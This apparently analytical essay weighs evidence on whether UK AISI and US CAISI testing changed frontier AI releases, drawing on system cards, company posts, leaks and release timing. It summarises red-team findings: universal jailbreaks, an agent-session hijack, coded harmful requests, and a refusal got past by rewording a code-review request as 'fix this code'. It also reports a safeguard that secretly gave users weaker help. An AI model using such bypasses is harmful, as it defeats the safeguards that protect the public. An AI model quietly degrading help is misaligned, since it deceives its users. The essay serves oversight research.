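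Statements that officials would rather not make deserve more weight. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter from AISI, published in September 2026, which relayed Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. AISI was keen to advertise its access, so it had little reason to invent this. The letter nearly rules out that AISI's own tests of Mythos 5.1 changed the model's release, although AISI's work on earlier models could still have had some effect. In the 12 October speech that The Tribune reports, Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon as a model under test and described the purpose of the tests, but gave no result.

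The next day AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. He acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reported. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. Their testimony establishes what AISI can compel, but not how often companies follow its advice.

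Parliament has limited means of testing such evidence. Members who haven't seen the findings can't tell when a witness has left out something important, and a witness can decline to discuss secret details in public. The government can also be slow to answer. The human rights committee published its report on 14 September, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

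In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned de Zoete, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will act when public and company safety assessments differ. Companies may have acted every time so far. An investigator should look at these disagreements first, because a company that believes its model is ready, hears otherwise from AISI and then changes it would probably not have made the change alone.

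### Questions that would draw a checkable answer

Before the October hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published examples of questions it might ask about compulsory testing, incident reporting and competition between companies (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). These were sensible policy questions, but none was about what a past test had changed. At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic said how they would respond if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them about a dangerous model, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Such promises are much harder to check than an account of how a company responded to an actual warning.

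Committees can take evidence in private, and several useful questions need only a number or a yes or no in public:

| Question for AISI | How a committee could check the answer |
|---|---|
| For how many releases in the past year did you report a flaw at least a week before launch? | Dated reports and launch dates |
| How many of those developers then changed a safeguard, the launch date or the first customers? | Release plans from before and after the report |
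| How many of the flaws had the developer already found? | The developer's own test records, seen in private |
| How many flaws were still there at launch? | Results of repeated tests |
| Did you test Grok before its release, and did you test for sexualised images? | AISI's test plan and xAI's confirmation |

The third question matters most for counterfactual influence, and AISI may not be able to answer it without the developer's help. If it can't, the committee would at least learn that the government doesn't know how much its testing adds.

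A committee could also start from a release known to have changed. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the October hearing the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "we found it didn't refuse enough." He credited the company's own work. De Zoete appeared before the same committee that afternoon. Members could ask him whether AISI had tested that model and, if so, whether OpenAI received its report before deciding to scrap the release.

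## What developers have said, and how much their statements prove

Only the developer knows what it planned to release, when, and which flaws its own staff had already found. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with CAISI and AISI. These are the most detailed public accounts of what government testers found and what a company did in response.

A developer's account can support three claims: that the tester found a flaw, that the developer fixed it because of the tester's report, and that the flaw would otherwise have remained in the release. Only the third is about whether the release would have been different without the testing.

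OpenAI describes two projects. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user, and AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five examples of weaknesses in Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks.

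| Company and tester | What the tester found | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CAISI | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | Fixed both |
| OpenAI, AISI | Universal jailbreaks that its monitoring systems missed | Strengthened the monitoring |
| OpenAI, AISI | Product settings that let harmful content through unchecked | Corrected the settings |
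| Anthropic, both institutes | Hidden instructions that early classifiers missed | Patched the classifiers |
| Anthropic, both institutes | A universal jailbreak that escaped the usual detection | Redesigned the safeguards |
| Anthropic, both institutes | Harmful requests in coded form | Improved detection |
| Anthropic, both institutes | Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences | Improved the filters |
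| Anthropic, both institutes | A universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | Still working on it in September 2025 |

Only for the ChatGPT Agent flaws does either company say both that the product was already public and how long the repair took.

### Two flaws in a product that was already public

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked. After the product came out in July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in the released version. According to OpenAI, CAISI's staff found two and at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The staff later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged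 in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50% is based on. It counts the one business day from CAISI's report of a working attack, which leaves out the time between noticing the flaws and learning to exploit them. One business day may also span a weekend. CAISI knows when it sent the report and could contradict OpenAI, but its public statement includes neither figure. OpenAI also doesn't say whether CAISI tried the attack again after the repair.

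Still, the account is good evidence that CAISI found the flaws and that OpenAI fixed them because of CAISI's report. It can't show that the finding changed the launch, because OpenAI had already released the product. But that timing also makes it the best evidence in either post that a government tester found something the company had missed. When a tester reports a flaw before launch, nobody can know whether the company would have caught it in time. In this case, OpenAI launched the product without fixing the flaws. It could have known about them and accepted the risk, but it would have had little reason to leave them in when it could fix them in a day.

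The launch and the testing both took place in July, so attackers probably had a few weeks at most to exploit the flaws. How long the flaws would have lasted without CAISI is uncertain. Another researcher might have found them in August, or nobody might have found them for a year. OpenAI says that finding them required innovation from CAISI, which suggests that others would have taken longer, though OpenAI was also complimenting a partner. CAISI learned about the system from its early access, so testing arranged before the launch may have improved the product afterwards without changing the launch.

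### Four months of attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards

AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would attack again.

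AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. It does not say that every report led to a repair.

OpenAI gives some of the detail in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In the card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI counts seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and says it patched them all. That is compatible with "more than a dozen" reports over a longer period, although one report may not correspond to one attack. The early rounds used an older model, o3, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI still planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing, so when the card came out, readers had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked.

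This is fairly strong evidence that AISI's reports led to repairs before a launch. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have launched with those seven weaknesses without AISI, because others were also looking for weaknesses. Sixteen experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, spent 40 hours on the product and found three weaknesses that each let testers past some of the defences but not all. OpenAI does not say whether any of these overlapped with AISI's seven.

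The GPT-5 card offers a better comparison. OpenAI reports that AISI found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's own refusals, one of which also got past every other layer of protection. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the same model and found no attack that got past every layer and still produced high-quality answers. So AISI seems to have found an attack that another capable team missed, and AISI's inside information probably helped.

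But OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", so it apparently released GPT-5 before finishing the repair. The finding led to a repair but did not delay the launch. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would set off many warnings and eventually lose their account. The post of 12 September doesn't mention that the repair was unfinished when the GPT-5 card came out.

OpenAI reports AISI's opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger over the four months, much as Anthropic later reported CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. Such a report deserves some weight because the institute could publicly object if the company misrepresented its opinion. But OpenAI's other testers were also working during the months when AISI was testing the safeguards, so AISI's opinion doesn't show that its own testing caused the improvement.

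### Anthropic's examples have no dates

Anthropic says that CAISI and AISI tested several versions of its classifiers before deployment on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the testers found weaknesses "both before and after deployment". It gives five examples but doesn't say which were found before deployment, which model each one concerned, or which institute found it. So readers can't tell whether any of the five changed a particular release.

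The missing dates matter even for the weaknesses in "early classifiers". If the testers found them in a prototype that Anthropic was about to replace anyway, the public might never have used a product that contained them. If the classifiers were already protecting a public model, Anthropic made the repair after the release, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

The redesign is the most informative of the five examples. Anthropic says that a universal jailbreak "prompted" it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one weakness, which would have taken much less work. But Anthropic may have been considering a redesign already, in which case the jailbreak might have affected only the timing. Anthropic could clear this up by saying whether it had planned the redesign before it received the report.

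Both companies come closest to a counterfactual claim when they explain why they want outside testers. Anthropic says its public bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that need deep technical knowledge. OpenAI says outside experts help it "spot issues we might otherwise miss". Both statements are plausible, but they are about outside experts in general, including those at private firms.

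### Credit for government testers in later system cards

In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and that it succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made "several updates" to its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final result because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI gave it. The sequence suggests that AISI's report led to the updates, although OpenAI doesn't describe them. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns, but doesn't say whether it blocked AISI's.

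OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, gives AISI more explicit credit. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI improved the system in response. OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, which leaves open whether it succeeded. It makes a stronger claim about the findings of four private testing organisations, saying it had mitigated all of them before launch. OpenAI released the model although AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

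It is less clear that AISI's testing led to changes in GPT-5.6 that would not have happened otherwise than it is for the 2025 products. The four private organisations began work on 3 June, were also looking for universal jailbreaks, and had much of the same inside information. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks, the best of which succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after further repairs. Somebody else might therefore have found AISI's jailbreaks. But AISI kept finding new ones within hours, so the other testing had evidently left gaps.

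The GPT-5.6 card doesn't credit anyone with prompting its largest safeguard change. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on Sol, its flagship version of GPT-5.6, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It describes this as a more conservative approach while it strengthens the system against attackers who adapt. AISI's repeated success could have been one reason for the caution, in which case its influence went well beyond individual patches, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was.

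In other passages, developers mention government testing but don't name any change that resulted from it. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that CAISI found the model better than earlier GPT models at a set of hacking challenges, but only marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex when experts probed it. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In its account of government testing of GPT-5, OpenAI says that CAISI evaluated the model's capabilities and safeguards, but gives no result from CAISI. Anthropic lists both institutes among its outside testers on a page about its voluntary commitments.

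This silence is only weak evidence that the tests had no effect. A test of hacking ability doesn't reveal a flaw for the company to patch, but the result may still affect how tightly the company restricts the model. OpenAI says capability testing helped it decide which cyber uses of GPT-5.5 to focus on when designing safeguards, but it doesn't distinguish its own tests from the two governments' tests.

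### Costly admissions and cheap praise

A company is unlikely to invent a security hole in its own product to flatter a government, because customers and competitors would read the admission. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws is therefore strong evidence that the flaws existed and that CAISI found them. OpenAI published the account after the flaws were fixed, which made it less damaging, but even a repaired flaw is embarrassing in a product that people trust with their logged-in accounts.

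The same admission may be very credible yet provide almost no evidence about what would have happened without the tester. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company reports that a government tester found a serious flaw before launch. If the company is 20% likely to publish such a report when it is true and 1% likely to invent it, the likelihood ratio is 20, and someone who began at 50% should become 95% confident that the tester found the flaw. Now suppose the tester did find it, and the question is whether the company's own team would have missed it. The company might be 20% likely to publish the report if its team would have missed the flaw and 18% likely if its team would have caught it. The ratio is then only 1.1, and the probability that the team would have missed the flaw rises from 50% to 53%.

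The developers' praise for the institutes proves much less. Anthropic calls their perspective "invaluable" and says their work has "materially improved" its security. OpenAI calls their expertise "critical". Neither company would lose much by overstating these benefits. Both had voluntary agreements with the two governments, and companies that prefer voluntary testing to compulsory testing have an interest in showing that it works. OpenAI also lists increased adoption of AI among the results of the collaboration. A company whose government partners had been only moderately helpful would probably have praised them in much the same way.

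The most credible statements are those that make both the company and the testing programme look less effective. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by disclosing that a repair to GPT-5 was unfinished, or that AISI had broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards in every round and expected to do so again. These admissions suggest that AISI had a fairly modest influence on the two releases: its reports led to repairs, but OpenAI still launched GPT-5 with a repair unfinished and GPT-5.6 with more jailbreaks expected.

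A developer may also have reasons to understate a government's influence. If a government finding delayed a launch, the company might rather talk about its own high standards than tell customers that officials had found its product unsafe. When OpenAI told members of Parliament why it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, it credited its own work. That explanation may be entirely accurate, but it is also the one that reflects best on the company.

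### Fixed flaws are easier to publish than ignored ones

Companies choose which findings to describe. OpenAI and Anthropic both present their cases as examples, and a company looking for examples of successful collaboration will naturally choose flaws that it fixed. Suppose that a government tester reports 20 flaws. The company fixes ten, decides that six are too minor to matter and leaves four unresolved. It then publishes a post about five of the ten that it fixed. Readers see only successful repairs, although the company fixed just half of the reported flaws. A company that fixed 19 of the 20 could publish the same post. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its actual figures.

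Selective publication can also hide cases where testing did change a release. A company may leave out a serious flaw, even after fixing it, because describing it would help attackers or because the finding involves classified information. The published examples could therefore be less important than the unpublished ones.

System cards reduce the problem a little, because a card describes one model at the time of its release and usually discusses the remaining risks. That is why OpenAI disclosed the unfinished GPT-5 repair in a card but left it out of a post about the benefits of collaboration a month later. But the company still decides what goes into the card and can revise it later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and changed the alignment section six days later, recording the change in a public log. Anyone who wants to know what the company disclosed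 at launch should keep a copy of the original.

System cards also omit what could be the largest effects of testing. If a government finding persuaded a developer to abandon a model, the developer would normally not publish a card for it. Because cards cover only models that the developer decided were ready, they will tend to show testers contributing to patches, even if testers sometimes contribute to cancellations too.

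### Companies and governments cite one another

The government pages that refer readers to the two posts add little to them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* appeared on the same day and gave no findings of its own. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), released on 25 September, claimed that the companies had improved their security "as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". CAISI had some reason to advertise results, since the president's AI Action Plan had assigned it to work with American developers on security.

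CAISI knows what it reported but not why a company changed its product, so NIST relied on the companies for the reason. If Anthropic was wrong about why it redesigned its safeguards, NIST's statement is wrong too, and comparing the two accounts would not reveal the mistake.

Although NIST's summary says that CAISI worked in partnership with AISI, someone who read only the summary could also easily conclude that CAISI had improved several products before release. The companies' posts don't establish that. OpenAI credits CAISI with finding two flaws in a product that was already public, and credits AISI with the repairs to OpenAI's biological safeguards. Anthropic doesn't separate the two institutes' findings.

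News outlets have spread the companies' accounts. CyberScoop based its 2025 description of the collaborations on what the companies said. A year later, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) drew on Anthropic's 2025 account and reported that the findings had informed changes to the company's defences. A policymaker could now cite a company, two government bodies and two news outlets for the claim that testing improved Anthropic's safeguards, but all five citations would lead back to one post by Anthropic.

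GPT-5.5 is a better case because AISI published its own account. The Decoder reported that AISI described the six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI's updates and its own failure to verify the final safeguards. OpenAI's and AISI's accounts may not be wholly independent, since a company and a tester often discuss what each will publish, but AISI knew from its own work that the jailbreak had succeeded. OpenAI says the configuration problem was in the version it gave AISI, while The Decoder says it was in the deployed version. If OpenAI is right, AISI could still have tried the same jailbreak on the public product, and a dated result would have shown whether the updates had stopped it.

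## What leaks and unnamed sources have shown

Leaks can reveal what neither a government nor a developer meant to announce. The most detailed case concerns GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in two stages in the summer of 2026. Unnamed sources reported that the White House had asked for a limited release, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The case is good evidence that a government can change a release without a veto, but much weaker evidence that government testing changed this one.

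### How GPT-5.6 came out in two stages

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. Two people described the session to The Information, a technology news site, which also quoted a memo Altman sent to staff on Thursday. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

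Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* traced the request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, based on one unnamed source. It also reported that Altman had discussed the model on Wednesday with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

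OpenAI confirmed the request on Friday 26 June in its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* put the first group at around 20 companies. According to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

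On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that CAISI had tested the model further, that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions, and that the administration had now cleared a broad launch. A White House official denied that any clearance was needed or given. Late that night OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on Thursday 9 July, and it did.

### What the request changed

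The request almost certainly changed who could use the model in late June. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government and objected to it. A White House official later denied granting permission but, in the statement Axios printed, did not deny that someone had made a request.

The effect on the launch date is harder to measure. The public waited 13 days after the preview began, but the request caused the whole wait only if OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected partners in April, so OpenAI had a recent example to follow.

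OpenAI's post also gives two reasons for the staged release. One is the government's request. The other is that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model, and OpenAI says this uncertainty, together with the model's greater abilities, led it to choose stronger safeguards and a phased release. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the general launch. If OpenAI would have waited for that work anyway, the request changed which customers got early access but hardly changed the public release date.

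The request probably caused some of the delay, because OpenAI would have had less reason to complain about a wait it had already planned. But OpenAI also had an interest in blaming the government. It had confidentially filed to go public, and investors would probably rather hear that officials had asked for a pause than that the safety work was unfinished. A fair estimate is that the request delayed the release by between a few days and 13 days, and made the first group given access much smaller than OpenAI wanted.

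### Did a test finding play any part?

The government could have made the same request without testing anything, so an investigator has to ask separately whether a test finding prompted the request, lengthened the delay or changed a safeguard.

Axios' source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials could have learned this from a CAISI test, or from OpenAI's demonstrations or benchmark scores. OpenAI described Sol, the largest of the three models, as competitive with an early version of Mythos on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. None of the reports attributes the request to a CAISI finding.

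Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant agency had tested the model, which suggests that some testing was still to come. If so, the request may have been meant to make time for it. Testing would then have delayed the launch, but only because officials were waiting for the tests, not because of anything the testers found. And if officials would have held back a model this capable whether or not CAISI was ready to test it, testing had no effect on the request.

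Altman's memo is the best evidence on the length of the delay. On 25 June he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview, and the model was released on that schedule. A serious finding in early July would probably have pushed the launch back. A minor one might not have, because OpenAI could have fixed it within the fortnight, and "a couple of weeks" is vague enough that the launch could have slipped by several days and still fit. OpenAI told Axios that the government supported a broader launch barring any concerns in the additional testing period, so bad results could have delayed the launch, but this doesn't show that testing did delay it.

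We can check whether the safeguards changed by comparing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, with the card it published for the public launch on 9 July. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in June and for general availability in July. In the July card, OpenAI adds a sixth point to the June card's five main ones and claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much as before. Because the comparison is with earlier models, OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards before the preview began.

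Both cards also report how often the monitoring system caught high-risk examples in OpenAI's own tests. The overall rate for biology was 94.8% in both cards, and the rate for cyber was 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July. The published figures therefore show no large improvement during the preview, although OpenAI could have blocked particular jailbreaks that its examples didn't include. One well-documented repair came earlier, since the June card already reports that OpenAI had stopped its best automated attack.

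The July card describes changes that followed findings by a government tester, Britain's AISI, but it doesn't mention CAISI. AISI had attacked the cyber safeguards of the previous model, GPT-5.5, in the spring, so it would probably have tested GPT-5.6 without any request from Washington. The extra fortnight may still have helped. If some of AISI's testing took place during the preview, the American request gave OpenAI time to act on the findings before the public release.

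The June card lists no testing by AISI, but that does not necessarily mean AISI started late. The card also lacks the later section on four private testing organisations, which had had access since 3 June. OpenAI may have waited until the work was finished before describing it. The dates of each AISI testing round would show whether the request gave AISI more time.

### How to grade a leak

Readers cannot question an unnamed source, so they have to judge the report by its circumstances: whether the source had first-hand knowledge, whether there is a document, whether a second source learned the same thing independently, whether anyone later confirmed it, and what the source stood to gain.

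First-hand knowledge often covers less than it seems to. The Information described its two sources on Altman's staff session only as familiar with the matter. If they heard him speak, they are good witnesses to what he told his staff, but not to what the government had told him. If Altman had misunderstood or exaggerated the request, both sources would have repeated the mistake.

A document is better evidence than a recollection because it fixes the date and the wording. Altman's memo shows that, before the preview began, he expected the government to approve each customer. But anyone who writes to a whole company must expect a leak, so the memo is nearly a public statement. OpenAI said publicly, in milder terms, that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it supplied names and the government gave feedback. Altman's public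 complaint about the government picking the customers fits the memo's stronger wording.

A second source counts only if it learned the fact separately. Axios' source on the request named two White House offices and a reason, so that person probably had information from outside the staff session. Many later stories added much less. The Next Web (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting on the customer-by-customer approvals, and Roytburg and Nolan credited The Information with the original report. Even matching figures may not confirm each other. The Stack relayed Bloomberg's count of 20 partners with access through Amazon's Bedrock service, while Axios reported around 20 companies in all.

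Retellings can also state a claim more firmly than the source did. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, states as fact what the White House official disputed. Techopedia wrote that Lutnick had "reportedly" called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. That is much stronger than Axios' version, in which the two men discussed the model and Lutnick wanted assurance that agencies had tested it. Techopedia may have drawn on a better-informed account of the call, but the warning has not been established.

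OpenAI's post showed that the leaks were right about the request, which is a reason to trust those sources somewhat more on other matters, but it didn't show that they understood the government's reasons. The July source was right that a broad launch was coming, so that person was probably close to the decision. But the launch would have happened on the same day whether the administration had cleared it or merely stopped objecting, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

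A source's motives matter most when nobody else can check the claim. The person who told Axios about the "Mythos-like" capability also said that the administration was not suddenly taking a heavier hand. That sounds like someone defending the government, and such a person would have had reason to describe the request as a response to an exceptional model. The explanation may be right, but it would deserve more weight if it came from a source who disliked the policy.

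| Claim about GPT-5.6 | Where it came from | Later confirmation | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government asked for a limited release | Two people familiar with the matter, Altman's memo, Axios' source | OpenAI, the next day | Established |
| The government approved each customer | Altman's memo | OpenAI described sending names and getting feedback | Very likely |
| The model's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request | One source | None | Plausible |
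| CAISI tested further during the preview | One source | None from OpenAI's launch card | Likely |
| The administration cleared the public launch | One source | The launch followed, but a White House official denied any clearance | Likely that officials stopped objecting; formal approval disputed |
| A CAISI finding changed the date or a safeguard | Nobody | None | Unsupported |

### Leaks about access and about an unpublished study

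In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given AISI the access to unreleased models that ministers had announced at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. Google DeepMind had given it some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico on the record that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. His comment made the report more credible, because his company had good reason to look cooperative.

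The gap in access did not last. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by December the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1. But for the months before these tests, the report is more decisive evidence than anything in the GPT-5.6 leaks. If AISI had no access to a company's unreleased models, its findings could not have changed them. The company might still have improved a model because it expected a later test.

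In August 2025 WIRED described an American study that the government had never published. At a security conference in October 2024, researchers in a NIST-backed exercise had found 139 ways to make AI systems misbehave. The systems included Meta's Llama, which anyone could already download. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST had withheld the study and other AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Leaks in 2026 revealed that CAISI had also halted publication, which makes it easier to believe that officials would withhold finished work for political reasons.

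The study is poor evidence about influence on releases. The exercise tested systems that people were already using, so it could not have changed their launch. The news coverage focused on officials suppressing a report, not on whether Meta or anyone else fixed the 139 problems, which someone investigating influence would want to know.

### Why leaks favour conflict

The GPT-5.6 request was likely to leak because Altman told the whole staff, around 20 outside companies had to learn about their access, and many more customers were waiting. Both sides also had reasons to want coverage, since OpenAI wanted a different process and people close to the administration wanted to explain why they had stepped in. Once the story was out, critics treated it as a question about power. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Roytburg and Nolan at Fortune that the country had had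 an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

A routine fix has none of these features. Suppose AISI reports a jailbreak on Monday, an engineer adjusts a classifier on Wednesday, and the model comes out on Friday as planned. Perhaps a dozen people would know about the fix, none of them would have a grievance, and a reporter who heard about it would struggle to interest an editor. Yet ministers and companies claim this kind of influence more often than any other.

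Findings that a company ignored stay hidden for different reasons. A company that released a model with a known flaw won't want to publicize it. The testers may be unhappy, but AISI restricts each exercise to staff who need to know about it, so a leaker would be easy to identify. A leak could also lose the institute its access to the next model. These findings are therefore likely to leak only after a conflict has made someone angry enough to take the risk.

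Leaks can make disputes seem much more common than they are, as an invented example shows. Suppose government testers report 100 findings, and developers fix 70, ignore 20 and dispute the other 10. If the chance of a leak is 1% for a fix, 5% for an ignored finding and 50% for a dispute, we should expect about seven leaks, five of them about disputes. Someone who learned about testing only from the press would think it mostly produced quarrels, although 90 of the 100 findings caused none.

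The same bias affects what we can conclude about releases with no leaks. Disputes over access, such as the reported American request to test new models before AISI does, tend to reach reporters, so the absence of a leak makes it somewhat less likely that officials and the developer fought over access. But on these figures, 99% of quiet fixes and 95% of ignored findings never leak, so the absence of a leak is almost no help in judging which of those two happened.

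## What the timing of releases and safeguard changes shows

When a developer tightens a safeguard or delays a launch a few days after a government test, the test may have been the reason. To check, an investigator needs three dates: when the developer received the finding, when it made the change, and when it last had a different plan. Usually only the date of the change is public.

Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can confirm one. A finding that arrived on Thursday can't have caused a repair that went live two days earlier, although the developer may have made the repair because it knew a test was coming. If the finding came first, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the developer makes such changes anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is 90% likely to change a safeguard within a week if a finding prompts it to. In a quiet month, when it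 changes its safeguards in only 5% of weeks, a change straight after a finding has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability that the finding had an influence from 30% to 89%. In the last weeks before a launch, when the same developer might change its safeguards in 60% of weeks, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises from 30% to 39%. Pre-deployment testing takes place in these busy weeks, when timing is least informative.

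### Fable 5 up to its launch

Anthropic's plans for Claude Fable 5 are better documented than most. In April 2026 the company released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in its Project Glasswing programme. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. On 9 June it released a new model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, and to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers that hand risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

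In its launch post, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It said outside testing organisations had also failed to find one that worked on long hacking tasks, although AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models quotes AISI's findings more fully. Within a few hours, AISI's staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to carry out a whole one. AISI described these results as interim, from a "compressed testing window", and was still testing when the model came out.

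Anthropic had given AISI the final launch version of the cyber safeguards, so these findings came too late to influence their design. The company could still have postponed the launch or made a last-minute change, but it reported neither. The clearest effect of the findings was that Anthropic disclosed a weakness in its launch post that it might not otherwise have known about.

AISI also tested the hacking ability of earlier versions of the model, saved during training. It found these versions about as capable as Mythos Preview, and they completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Those results may have come early enough to affect the safeguards. But Anthropic would probably have built the safeguards whatever AISI found, because Mythos 5 also matched or beat Mythos Preview in the company's own tests, and Anthropic had decided by April that a model like this needed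 strong safeguards before a public release.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed another of Fable 5's safeguards. The original version detected requests for help with building advanced language models and gave less effective help without telling the user. The new version openly passes those requests to an Opus model. Public criticism is a more likely reason for the change than AISI's testing. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" over the hidden restriction and quoted Anthropic's apology to WIRED for making "the wrong tradeoff". Someone who knew only the dates might have credited AISI, because it had been attacking Fable's cyber safeguards that same week.

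### The suspension and Amazon's report

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, names Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the sender. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

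The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. According to Fortune (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, wrote in an open letter that the researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to "review the code for security issues", and it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it produced patches, which the researchers turned into scripts by hand.

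| Date in 2026 | Event | Main public source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 while AISI is still testing it | Anthropic, quoting AISI |
| Not public | Amazon's researchers report the jailbreak | Anthropic, and a source close to the White House |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls | Anthropic and David Sacks, an adviser to the president |
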